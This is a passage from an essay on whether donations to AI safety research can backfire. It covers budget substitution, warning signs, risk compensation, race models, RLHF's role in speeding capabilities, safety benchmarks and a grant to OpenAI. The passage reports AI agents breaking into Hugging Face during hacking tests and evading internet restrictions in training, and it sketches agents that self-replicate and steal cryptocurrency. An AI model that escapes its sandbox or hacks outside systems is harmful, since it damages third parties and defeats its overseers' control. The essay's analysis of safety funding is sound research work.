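Donated research can also make a company's safety spending more productive. If a charity discovers how to read some of a model's plans, a company may hire engineers to adapt the method to its products. Suppose each donated dollar leads the company to move 50 cents from its capabilities budget to safety, so that *c* = −0.5. With *a* still at −0.5, the effect is 1.5 + 0.25 = 1.75. In the previous section, where the extra 50 cents came from another safety funder, the effect was only 1.15 because that money was already doing good.

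The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project may be an example of government and companies responding to donor-funded safety work. The institute announced the project in summer 2025 to fund alignment research by outside teams and give them computing power and advice from its scientists. In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million, about a fifth of the fund. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries.

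Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, said that the company's £5.6 million contribution "complements our internal alignment work", according to Computer Weekly's *UK AI alignment project gets OpenAI and Microsoft boost*. If that is right, OpenAI has increased its safety spending and used the extra money to fund research by independent teams. But the money might otherwise have gone to its own alignment staff. Manifund found no published breakdown of what each backer gave, so it's hard to tell whether philanthropic money helped to attract the companies. The British government's backing may have mattered more.

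The same question applies to a larger British project. Stan (2026) reported in *UK funds £100m AI biosecurity lab with OpenAI and Anthropic* that the government is putting £100 million into the laboratory and the two companies are adding up to £200 million in credits and model access rather than cash. Researchers may find the access valuable, but the companies' contribution shouldn't be counted as £200 million taken out of their capabilities budgets.

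These contributions are a poor substitute for data on each company's safety budget over several years and what it planned to spend before outside money arrived. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes safety research as moving away from universities towards companies and better-resourced nonprofits. That trend is consistent with donors and companies encouraging each other, but also with companies expanding regardless of donations.

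### When fewer accidents mean fewer rules

A warning sign is a visible AI failure, short of catastrophe, that leads companies or governments to take more care. The same forum post compares this process to a thermostat. Failures make people more aware of the risk, so they put more effort into safety. As failures become rarer, people relax and put in less effort. A donor who pays to prevent some failures may only cause companies and governments to do less, leaving safety about where it was.

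A donation to safety work could do harm if time is short. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* divides AI progress into three phases. In the first, AI systems could not take over the world even if nobody tried to control them. In the second, they could unless people used control measures, safeguards such as monitoring and restricted access that work even against a system with bad intentions. In the third, control no longer works, and people depend on the systems having acceptable goals. A failure in the first phase may lead to a treaty, while one in the third may be the catastrophe. The paper would therefore favour more warning signs early on, even a serious one in which AI agents copy themselves, hack data centres and steal cryptocurrency before people contain them.

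Whether a safety grant does net harm can depend on how likely governments are to respond to an AI incident with new laws. Suppose a grant pays for a better way to keep agents inside their test environments, which cuts the chance of a serious incident by one percentage point. Suppose also that such an incident would have a 10% chance of producing a law that cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe by one percentage point. By making the law less likely, the grant would raise the probability of catastrophe by 1% × 10% × 1%, or ten in a million. It would do net harm unless the new method directly reduced that probability by at least as much. If an incident had only a 1% chance of producing the law, the method would need to reduce the probability by only one in a million.

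The forum post describes the likely harm as small because, even without the donation, a company might fix the problem after an earlier, smaller failure and so prevent the larger warning sign.

### What happened after the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. The warning-sign argument depends on events like this one, which are visible and alarming but not catastrophic.

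OpenAI reacted within weeks. In *Path to Astra* (2026), the company describes a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares its newest models for release and a longer hold, until 28 August, on its largest planned training run. Axios reported that OpenAI would also rewrite its safety rules. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking ability and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

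AI executives' attitudes also changed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for developing capabilities more slowly so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to back an international effort to make this possible.

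OpenAI and Anthropic might have slowed down for a while even without the Hugging Face attack, because both had other reasons for caution. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out a critical level of hacking ability in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic had found that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests, according to the Anadolu Agency.

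The slowdown was also brief. OpenAI began releasing Astra on 3 September, less than two months after the attack. On 20 September, another OpenAI agent got around restrictions on its internet access during training. The company then announced a much broader pause covering its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. This fits the thermostat in one respect, since a further failure brought a stronger response. That failure also suggests that OpenAI's measures after the first one were not enough.

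Governments took fewer binding measures. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation of OpenAI, according to Axios. On 29 September, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditors, which NDTV Profit described as voluntary and legally unenforceable. The US Federal Trade Commission was also investigating AI companies, but Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. The British government's AI update of 7 September listed no bill on the most advanced AI.

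This record supports the claim that companies take more care after a visible failure, at least for a few weeks. It gives much less support to the claim that such a failure leads to binding rules, though three months is a short time to pass a law. A donor who would reject good safety research in the hope that a failure will bring regulation needs to believe both claims.

Governments can also misread a warning or respond badly. Fudenberg and Koh mention critics who fear that intervention would mainly protect established AI companies from competition. The forum post's author thinks donors can help here, and reports that German politicians are shocked when a friend who advises them explains the Hugging Face attack in detail. If many officials know only that "an AI hacked a company", a donor may do more good by paying people to explain the last incident than by hoping for another.

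The failures also harm real companies, such as Hugging Face, and agents that stole cryptocurrency would harm real people. The next incident might not stay small, because nobody knows exactly when AI systems will pass from one phase to the next. The forum post describes leaving control measures off until they are necessary as ideal, but acknowledges uncertainty about how long companies would need to install them, so a company that waited could easily act too late.

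Safety work can also produce warnings without an accident. The attack on Hugging Face came to light partly because it reached an outside victim, but good monitoring could catch a similar attempt before it left the company's own systems. Governments would then get much of the same evidence with less harm, but only if the company disclosed the incident. This argument is therefore much weaker against research that detects bad behaviour when someone outside the company can see the results.

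### When safer systems encourage more risk

People sometimes respond to protection by taking more risk. A driver who feels protected, for example, may accept a higher chance of crashing in return for a faster journey. *Alignment Backfire* (2026) credits the theory to Wilde, who proposed in 1982 that people have a target level of risk and become less careful when a safety device takes them below it. In the standard example, from 1975, the economist Sam Peltzman linked compulsory seat belts to more aggressive driving, which offset part of the belts' protection. Later researchers linked compulsory helmets in youth ice hockey to more aggressive play.

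Suppose an AI developer will deploy a system only if it thinks the risk of a catastrophe is below 5%. Its new system has a risk of 8%, so the developer waits. Donor-funded researchers then find a way to cut the risk to 4%, and the developer deploys. The research made the system safer, but without it the developer might not have deployed the system at all.

Let *d* be the probability that someone would have deployed the system at 8% risk anyway. The total risk is 8% × *d* without the research and 4% with it, so the research raises the total risk if *d* is below one half. The table shows how this changes with the size of the improvement.

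| Research cuts the risk from 8% to | Does the careful developer deploy? | Total risk with the research | When total risk rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | No | 6% × *d* | Never |
| 4% | Yes | 4% | If *d* is below 50% |
| 1% | Yes | 1% | If *d* is below 12.5% |

A small safety improvement is harmless here because it doesn't change the careful developer's decision. A very large improvement is nearly always good. Research is dangerous when it brings the risk just under the limit.

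The example exaggerates the harm by assuming the developer would wait indefinitely. If the developer would have found its own fix a year later and deployed at 4%, the donation has mostly brought the risk forward. The developer might also raise its limit. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some AI companies have recently revised their safety frameworks after crossing earlier risk thresholds or when regulations took effect. If a developer would have raised its limit from 5% to 8% once the limit became inconvenient, *d* is close to 1, and the research halves the risk.

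### A race in which safety research backfires

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a preliminary working paper, gives a fuller account of when this can happen. It models two states racing to use a new technology, such as an AI weapon, for military or political advantage. Each state has one of three levels of knowledge and a fixed chance of moving up a level in each period. Until it reaches the top level, a state can wait or use the most powerful version it knows how to build. At the second level, it can also choose a weaker version that it understands better. The more powerful version gives a state a better chance of winning but a higher risk of a disaster that would hurt both states. At the top level, the technology is safe and works every time.

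A disaster does each state 1 unit of harm, and losing the race does it *e* units, which the paper calls enmity. Enmity is always less than 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster. The higher the enmity, the closer losing comes to being as bad as a disaster.

With the values used in the paper's charts, the weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly each time a state tries it. The powerful version has a 5% chance of failing harmlessly. Each state has a 25% chance per period of learning more. If two states are both at the second stage of knowledge, with enmity of 0.3, and the powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster, both states prefer the weaker version. The total probability that their race ends in disaster is then about 8.7%.

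Safety researchers now cut the powerful version's risk from 22% to 16%. The lower risk leads both states to switch to the powerful version, which raises the total probability of disaster to about 16.8%. The researchers would have to cut its risk below about 8.3% to make disaster less likely than it was before their work.

If enmity is 0.6 instead, the states are so afraid of losing that they use the powerful version even at 22%. The same research then doesn't make them more reckless, and it reduces the total probability of disaster from about 23.1% to 16.8%. So safety research is more likely to backfire when the competitors are already fairly cautious.

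Stafford and colleagues prove that, for two equally advanced states, the total risk can jump in this way if the weaker version is safe enough and its chance of success is neither very low nor very high. A weaker version that almost never works is no real alternative to the powerful one. The result also holds when the model includes more competitors, and when a disaster harms only the state that causes it.

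The model simplifies by assuming that both states know the risks exactly, that research advances at the same speed whatever they spend, and that they always settle on the least dangerous pattern of behaviour that neither has a reason to abandon. It also leaves out AI companies' regulators, customers and employees, and the companies' disagreement about whether the risk is 1% or 50%. Stafford and colleagues suggest that researchers should sometimes hold back a partial improvement until it is large enough to reduce the total risk, or work on making a less powerful version safer so that states choose it instead. They do not conclude that safety research is generally harmful.

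Robert Trager and colleagues built a related model, which the group Modeling Cooperation turned into an online tool. The group's *Announcing the SPT Model web app for AI governance* explains that competition can eliminate the benefit of a safety discovery, because companies use the discovery to deploy more powerful systems at the old level of risk. The benefit remains if companies are already at their performance boundary, where further gains would be too expensive. Reckless companies are more likely to be at this boundary, so they may be the least able to become more reckless.

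Modeling Cooperation also considers it highly unlikely that a safety discovery would raise total risk in practice. In its model, that happens only if the discovery improves safety at every level of performance and a particular mathematical rule determines who wins the race. This is a good reason to expect risk compensation to waste part of a donation more often than it makes one harmful.

### Making it safer to run ahead, or helping safety catch up

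The type of safety research also matters in a race between companies. Fudenberg and Koh model two companies that can each change how fast they develop AI. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate, slower than the companies' top speed. A disaster, which would end both companies' profits, becomes possible only when the more advanced company gets ahead of that knowledge. If both companies keep pace with safety knowledge, there is no risk of disaster, but their profits grow more slowly.

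Suppose the companies' profits would grow by 10% a year if both raced at top speed, and safety knowledge advances half as fast. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the risk of disaster is the same however far they get ahead of safety knowledge. Racing together is then more profitable than pacing together when that risk is below 5% a year. If donor-funded research cuts the risk from 6% to 4%, racing becomes the more profitable choice, and companies that were keeping to a safe pace might accept a 4% annual risk of disaster.

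If the research instead speeds up the growth of safety knowledge from 50% to 70% of the companies' top speed, racing pays better than pacing only when the annual risk is below 3%. Pacing gives up less profit in this case because the companies can move faster without getting ahead of safety knowledge. An emergency safeguard for a system that nobody understands seems closer to the first kind of research, and progress in understanding the system seems closer to the second, though a real project could easily do both.

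Faster safety research doesn't guarantee that AI companies will hold back. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, the companies may settle into either racing or pacing, and that racing can persist even when safety knowledge advances almost as fast as the companies can advance. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the companies care only about profits. Companies that also cared about the wider damage from a disaster would find it easier to hold back.

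Experimental evidence on AI races is beginning to appear. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) tested how people behaved in a simple racing game. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and once both players had chosen it, they were more likely to keep choosing it. This supports the idea that competition affects how much risk people accept. But neither this experiment nor studies of drivers and hockey players shows how an AI company responds when a charity gives it a better safety technique.

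### Which research these arguments spare

The table gives my rough judgement of how the arguments apply to different kinds of work. I assume AI systems are still too weak to take over, which is when the warning-sign argument is strongest.

| Work a donor might fund | Would companies pay for it? | Visible warning signs | Willingness to deploy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making current agents follow instructions | Very likely | Fewer | Probably higher |
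| Control measures for current systems | Increasingly likely | Fewer outside the company | Probably higher |
| Independent tests for deception | Some of it | More evidence, perhaps fewer accidents | Lower if a model fails, higher if it passes |
| Alignment methods for much more capable systems | Unlikely for now | Little change | Little change until the methods work |
| Ways to verify a treaty or inspect companies | Unlikely | Little change | Probably lower |

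The work in the first two rows can still be worth funding. Researchers may learn from work on current agents how to align later ones, and control measures will be essential if systems become dangerous before alignment methods work. Donations for this work are easiest to justify when companies clearly won't do it in time. Research on alignment methods for future systems avoids most of these problems for now, but methods that turn out to work only fairly well could still encourage a developer to deploy a system.

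Inspections could make it easier for AI companies to keep to a safe pace. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, this is harder when companies can hide their progress, because one can build a large lead before the other notices. Manifund reports that the Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting supervised inspections between leading AI companies. The inspections would look for security risks before release, such as leaks and agents escaping from test environments. Companies have little reason to pay for a rival's inspectors, so the prize seems unlikely to replace much of their own spending, but they may refuse to take part.

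The forum post recommends funding policy advocacy and research on verifying treaties. Companies can also respond to advocacy, by spending more on lobbying. The post argues that this would at least cost them money, that the public distrusts technology companies, and that extra lobbying would eventually bring smaller returns. These hopes are reasonable, but the post offers no data for them. If a company can answer a $1 million campaign with $10 million of its own, a donor needs a reason to think the campaign will still change a politician's mind.

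## Whether safety research speeds up AI capabilities

Safety research can also raise the risk from AI by making AI systems more powerful or leading developers to build them sooner. This is called a capability spillover. Suppose a charity discovers how to make an unreliable AI agent follow instructions. The agent deletes users' files less often, but it is also now good enough to sell, and the developer spends the revenue on a larger model that nobody knows how to control.

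Safety research can speed up AI capabilities even if no company cuts its safety budget or accepts more risk in response. For a donation to do net harm this way, the research must bring dangerous AI closer, the lost time must have been useful for reducing the risk, and the harm from losing that time must outweigh the research's safety benefit. People dispute all of these claims.

### When sooner is worse

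Alignment research could bring powerful AI sooner by making systems trustworthy enough to use. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) points out, developers can't make much use of an unsafe or uncontrollable system, either in products or to automate research. However, safety researchers are a small part of the AI field and mostly aren't trying to speed it up, so they usually contribute little to its pace. When they do find a useful technique, a company eager to sell its agent might have found it a few months later anyway.

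A faster pace would probably leave the world less prepared. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) explains that researchers can use each generation of AI systems to study safety, but if development goes twice as fast, they have half as long to do so before the next generation arrives. They therefore make less progress on safety before each new level of capability. Governments would also have less time to write laws and negotiate treaties.

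Some people think earlier AI would be better, or at least no worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) predicts that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, will raise living standards and deepen human knowledge. It argues that never building AGI would mean giving up massive benefits. By the same reasoning, each year of delay does harm, since some people will die waiting for a medicine that AI could have helped to discover. A donor who cares about people's welfare in general might accept slightly more risk from AI in return for earlier cures, though the benefits of earlier AI don't affect whether a donation raises that risk.

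The alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubts that delay reduces the risk much. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), he argues that most effective safety work will happen when researchers can study systems that are close to being dangerous. Holding back useful techniques may also create an overhang, a gap between what AI could already do and what people have noticed, which makes progress more abrupt when someone closes it. Critics replied in the comments that an overhang does no harm if people use the extra time to agree not to rush, and that more advanced AI helps reckless developers as well as careful ones.

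The harm from speeding up AI capabilities depends heavily on when safety researchers lose time. Few people worked on AI safety in 2018, so little research was lost if they had a week less that year. Losing a week just before the first dangerous system could prevent far more research, because many more people would have spent that week studying the system's immediate predecessors.

### A break-even calculation

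Let *s* be the amount by which a research result directly cuts the probability of an AI catastrophe, *v* the amount by which an extra year of preparation would cut it, and *t* the number of years by which the result brings dangerous AI forward. The net reduction in risk is

*s* − *vt*,

which is negative if *t* is greater than *s*/*v*.

Suppose the result cuts the risk by 0.01 percentage points and a year of preparation cuts it by 2 points. Bringing AI forward by 0.01/2 = 0.005 years, or about 1.8 days, would then cancel the gain. The table shows how much this break-even time depends on the value of preparation.

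| Value of a year's preparation | Acceleration that cancels a 0.01-point gain |
|---|---|
| 0.2 points | 18 days |
| 2 points | 1.8 days |
| 10 points | 9 hours |

Few pieces of research bring dangerous AI forward by as much as two days. Suppose 20,000 people, each contributing equally, would otherwise need ten years to build it. That is 200,000 years of work in total. To shorten the ten years by 1.8 days, a safety result would have to save them 0.05% of that work, or 100 years of one person's labour. An ordinary interpretability paper probably saves far less, though a method that every AI company adopts might save that much.

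An ordinary paper also cuts the probability of catastrophe by less than 0.01 points. If it cuts the risk by a hundredth of that, saving AI developers one person-year of work would cancel the gain. A small project is therefore no safer than a large one unless its contribution to AI capabilities is small relative to its safety benefit.

Results look worse in this calculation if somebody else would have found them in time. If a company would have discovered the same safeguard a year later, but still before dangerous systems existed, *s* may be close to zero. The early discovery may still have brought forward the company's products and the revenue from them.

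### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The best-known dispute over whether safety research speeds up AI capabilities is about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method that alignment researchers helped develop and AI companies adopted for their chatbots.

A language model first learns to predict text, which doesn't by itself make it a helpful assistant. In RLHF, people compare pairs of the model's answers and choose the better one. A second model, called the reward model, learns from their choices to give each answer a score *r*. In the usual version, the probability that someone prefers answer A to answer B is

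1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B)).

For example, if one answer scores one point higher than another, people should prefer it about 73% of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce higher-scoring answers.

RLHF appealed to alignment researchers because people can often recognise good behaviour, but nobody can write down a complete rule for it. Christiano first wrote about the method in 2015, and in 2017 he joined OpenAI, then a nonprofit, to work on it full-time. He saw it as a first step towards methods in which AI systems help people judge work they couldn't evaluate alone. His colleague Geoffrey Irving started a team that applied RLHF to language models, and some of its members later began to use the results in products. Christiano left OpenAI at the start of 2021.

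In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, which it had trained with RLHF. By January, the chatbot had about 100 million monthly users, according to a UBS estimate that Reuters reported. If RLHF was responsible for that success, alignment researchers helped create the product that made AI companies and investors take language models far more seriously.

Christiano defended the work a few weeks later. He argued that researchers can't productively tackle harder alignment problems until they have implemented the basic solutions, and that most people won't take a speculative flaw in RLHF seriously if nobody has tried RLHF. He also thought companies could have achieved nearly the same results by training models to imitate good answers, and would have adopted RLHF anyway once it became commercially important. His "wild guess" was that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress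 by a few tenths of a per cent from 2017 to 2020, bringing powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. He also thought ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as about $10 billion of investment. Christiano replied that the underlying model had also improved since GPT-3, and that ChatGPT was free, easy to use and designed for conversation. Christiano also thought people hadn't realised how good language models had become, and he expected some product to show them soon.

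Comparing two OpenAI models might have settled the question. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on answers that human reviewers rated highly, and trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with RLHF. Christiano considered the improvement real but modest. However, OpenAI may have changed other things between the two models, and chatbots that differ little on ordinary questions may still differ greatly in how often they embarrass the company that owns them.

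Habryka's example was Sydney, the erratic chatbot Microsoft added to Bing in early 2023. It had apparently been trained with the next best alternative to RLHF, and he thought the result was commercially unusable. Another commenter blamed poor training, because Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not. The claim that Microsoft hadn't used RLHF was an outsider's guess, so this is weak evidence for either side.

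Christiano and Habryka disagreed less about the numbers than their tone suggests. Habryka put total AI investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept that figure. He estimated that without the release of ChatGPT, powerful AI would arrive 1 to 4 weeks later. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks, mainly because he thought the new money would go more directly towards AGI and feared a race between Google and Microsoft. The last column of this table applies the earlier assumption that a year of preparation is worth 2 percentage points.

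| Estimate | Powerful AI arrives sooner by | Increase in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on his own work from 2017 to 2020 | A few days | About 0.02 points |
| Christiano, on the release of ChatGPT | 1–4 weeks | 0.04–0.15 points |
| Habryka, on ChatGPT | 8–16 weeks | 0.3–0.6 points |

RLHF is responsible for only part of ChatGPT's effect. Habryka credited it with at least half, which would mean an increase in risk of 0.15 to 0.3 points. On his figures, the research was worthwhile only if it reduced the risk from later AI systems by at least that much. Neither he nor Christiano estimated this benefit in the same units.

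Another commenter argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because companies would have developed it anyway, or did harm by making AI more capable. Christiano answered that doing something sooner matters, and that a harmful effect doesn't prove that the total effect is harmful. His reply is sound, but timing matters for the harms as well as the benefits. If RLHF arrived two years early, companies had two more years to profit from it while alignment researchers built on it.

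The dispute remains unresolved in 2026, but some of the arguments still look sound. Habryka was right to expect fierce competition between AI companies. Christiano also seems to have been right that they would want RLHF for their own reasons, since customers need systems that follow instructions. But companies adopted RLHF after watching ChatGPT succeed, so their enthusiasm is not evidence of how soon they would have adopted it without OpenAI's example.

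Companies will probably pay for ordinary improvements to RLHF, so donors now have a good reason not to fund them. Christiano himself rejected the idea that progress on RLHF is automatically progress on alignment. It would be more promising to fund research on where human feedback fails, for example when a model has information showing that its answer is wrong but the person judging it lacks that information.

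### Interpretability and capability evaluations

Interpretability can also help people build better models, because a researcher who understands why a model works may see how to improve it. In 2022, for example, the designers of an experimental language model called H3 tested it on a simple copying task that Anthropic's interpretability researchers had studied. The interpretability work did contribute to model design in this case, but H3 didn't replace the standard design. A donor can reduce this risk by favouring research on detecting deception or hidden goals over research on making models learn more efficiently, although a project may shift from one to the other.

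Capability evaluations help governments and the public see which dangers are approaching, but they also give developers a target. A company can use a difficult test with computer-checkable answers to learn which training methods work, even if it never trains a model on the questions. Some safety researchers also build and study models designed to deceive or seek power. One commenter on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* objected that a realistic example of such a model would need some of the same capabilities as a dangerous one.

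Epoch AI, the donor-funded group that tracks AI progress, has faced both kinds of spillover. OpenAI paid for Epoch's FrontierMath benchmark, a collection of extremely hard mathematics problems, and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch did not reveal this until December 2024, when OpenAI announced its o3 model and the model's score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who wrote problems hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Epoch said OpenAI had verbally agreed not to train on the problems.

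In April 2025, three former Epoch staff founded Mechanize, which aims to automate all work and builds simulated workplaces for training AI agents. Donors had helped pay for the experience the founders gained at Epoch, just as they help pay to train people in safety programmes who then join AI companies.

These events don't show that funding Epoch was counterproductive. OpenAI could have commissioned mathematicians directly, and the founders of Mechanize might have started a similar company without working at Epoch. Epoch's data also inform people trying to regulate AI. Coefficient Giving knew about both events when it recommended $68 million for Epoch in 2026, so it evidently thinks the benefits are larger than the harms. But a donor to an organisation of this kind should ask which AI companies pay it, what they receive and whether the public will find out at the time.

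### What the Safetywashing study measured

Grantmakers could avoid capability spillovers more easily if they could measure them. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known attempt to separate progress on safety from progress on capabilities. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, a research charity. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting an improvement in capabilities as an advance in safety.

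They began with 26 chat models and 12 tests of general ability, including mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning. They put the results on a common scale, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of test scores that varied most between models. Each model's capability score was its value on that combination, which captured 70.8% of the variation in the results.

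They then ranked the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated the correlation between that ranking and the capability ranking. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated. Higher safety scores always mean safer behaviour, so a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
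|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral rules | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Quality of answers in conversation | 0.79 |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science, used to study how people can supervise AI | 0.78 |
| Calibration error on MMLU | Whether confidence matches accuracy | 0.20 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
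| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding ruthless behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating a user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of about 0.68 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks mainly tracked general capability. A company could therefore raise its score on TruthfulQA by training a larger model and call the result a safety improvement. They also warned that researchers may describe capability work as safety work to appeal to grantmakers.

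The study is good evidence that donors can waste money on such projects. If bigger models become more truthful anyway, a grant to improve truthfulness may solve a problem that was about to disappear. Sycophancy and knowledge of weapons increased as models became more capable, which is a reason to give these problems more attention.

The correlations don't show that research on truthfulness makes models more capable. Taller children read better than shorter ones because they are usually older, but reading lessons don't make children taller. Similarly, a technique that raises a model's TruthfulQA score may leave its other abilities unchanged. To detect a spillover, researchers would have to compare a model's general capabilities before and after applying the technique. Even that comparison would miss a technique that makes a model easier to sell without making it more capable.

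A low correlation also doesn't prove that a benchmark is useful or that research aimed at it has no spillover. The study left out interpretability because it lacked well-established benchmarks. A high correlation doesn't always count against the research that uses the benchmark. GPQA scores mostly reflect scientific knowledge, but researchers can hold the AI model constant and test whether a new method helps non-experts supervise it. Ren and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but argue that researchers tend to abandon rules like holding the model constant once a benchmark becomes popular.

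*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) raises a related problem that a capability score would miss. A system that follows instructions more reliably may also do so for a terrorist, even if it is no more intelligent. The paper says that whether alignment work increases the risk of misuse is an empirical question, and recommends that alignment researchers briefly assess this risk in their papers. Donors could easily request the same assessment in grant applications.

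### Later studies of safety benchmarks

Newer research supports the warning about benchmarks but makes the figure of one half look less meaningful. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They found that rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour were often more closely related to rankings on capability tests than to one another. On privacy and unsafe behaviour, the more capable models scored worse. But general capability did not explain why models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.

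Desai and colleagues also found that benchmarks scored by another AI model resembled one another more than benchmarks meant to measure the same property did. Two tests can therefore give similar results because they share a scoring method. This makes a correlation between a safety score and a capability score harder to interpret, especially if both come from multiple-choice questions.

A safety benchmark's correlation with general capability also depends on the metric used. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, which tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of what AI agents did. When safe and unsafe records were given equal weight, models' scores had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU, a test of general knowledge. When the score counted only how often a model recognised a safe record as safe, the correlation was 0.16. This correlation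 had been 0.85 for the first nine models tested, which shows that a small sample can mislead. On R-Judge's main metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 real models.

In another recent test, safety and capability were nearly unrelated. *PropensityBench* (2025) measures models' tendency to behave dangerously in areas such as cybersecurity and self-proliferation, and found a correlation of about 0.10 between safety and users' ratings of the models' general quality. This fits Ren and colleagues' tentative suggestion that scores on tests of what a model knows about good behaviour tend to rise with capability, while scores on tests of what it does often don't.

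Some researchers have used the 2024 results to choose their tests. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) measured safety with benchmarks whose scores Ren and colleagues had found not to rise with capability. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capability stays below a fixed limit.

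Such a rule would be hard to apply to real grants. A new project has no results to correlate, and a researcher could satisfy the rule by choosing a convenient benchmark. The rule would also reject some useful work just because capable models do well on the same test. Grantmakers would probably learn more by asking applicants who would use the result first, and whether an AI company would fund the work if the charity did not.

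### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

The clearest case of safety money reaching an AI developer is the $30 million over three years that Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, granted to OpenAI in March 2017. *OpenAI general support* (2017) explains why the funder made the grant. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with another director.

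When OpenAI asked about funding for safety research, Open Philanthropy proposed general support, which OpenAI could spend on anything. At the time, most of OpenAI's work was on advancing AI capabilities. Open Philanthropy expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership. It thought that a few organisations building advanced AI would have far more influence than those working only on safety, especially if transformative AI arrived within 20 years. It also expected that working closely with OpenAI would help it understand the field, meet leading researchers and encourage alignment research inside the company.

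The grant was very large by the standards of the time. In October 2017, Open Philanthropy gave $3.75 million over three years to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a charity that had worked on AI risk for much longer (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support*, 2017). Open Philanthropy also had personal ties to OpenAI. Dario Amodei and Christiano, both then at OpenAI, advised Open Philanthropy and shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties, but its judgement of OpenAI still wasn't independent.

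Critics objected almost immediately. Ben Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017) argued that if the money wasn't important to OpenAI, it must have been getting something else. He thought this was an endorsement as a safety project, which could be worth more than $30 million if it persuaded researchers worried about AI to work there.

In *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat*, a later discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one contributor defends the grant. The contributor says that OpenAI would have existed without it and that co-founder Sam Altman welcomed Open Philanthropy but did not need its money. According to the contributor, Karnofsky made room on the board for safety and governance concerns and encouraged other leaders to spend time on them. The contributor concedes that it is hard to show what a board would have done without one of its members.

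Another participant replied that critics compare the grant with a world in which OpenAI had less money or had to accept worse terms from investors, and that few believe the grant created OpenAI. This comparison seems right, and it makes the likely harm much smaller than if the grant had created the company. But the benefit must also be measured against what would have happened without the grant. If Altman would have listened to safety researchers anyway, the board seat achieved less.

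A seat on OpenAI's board did not give safety advocates lasting control. In 2019, OpenAI created a profit-making arm and accepted $1 billion from Microsoft. Karnofsky left the board in 2021. When the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, employees and investors revolted, he returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left. The episode showed that formal power over OpenAI was of little use without the support of its staff and investors.

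This does not prove that the grant was counterproductive. If each year of preparation lowers the risk by 2 percentage points, bringing dangerous AI forward by one week would raise it by about 0.04 points. To offset that, the grant would have had to reduce the risk by at least as much through Karnofsky's influence or what Open Philanthropy learned. There is no good public estimate of either the acceleration or the benefit. The case does show that a donor who wants influence over a developer should ask how long it will last, because the developer keeps the money and the endorsement after the donor's representative leaves.

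### Safety concern and the founding of AI companies

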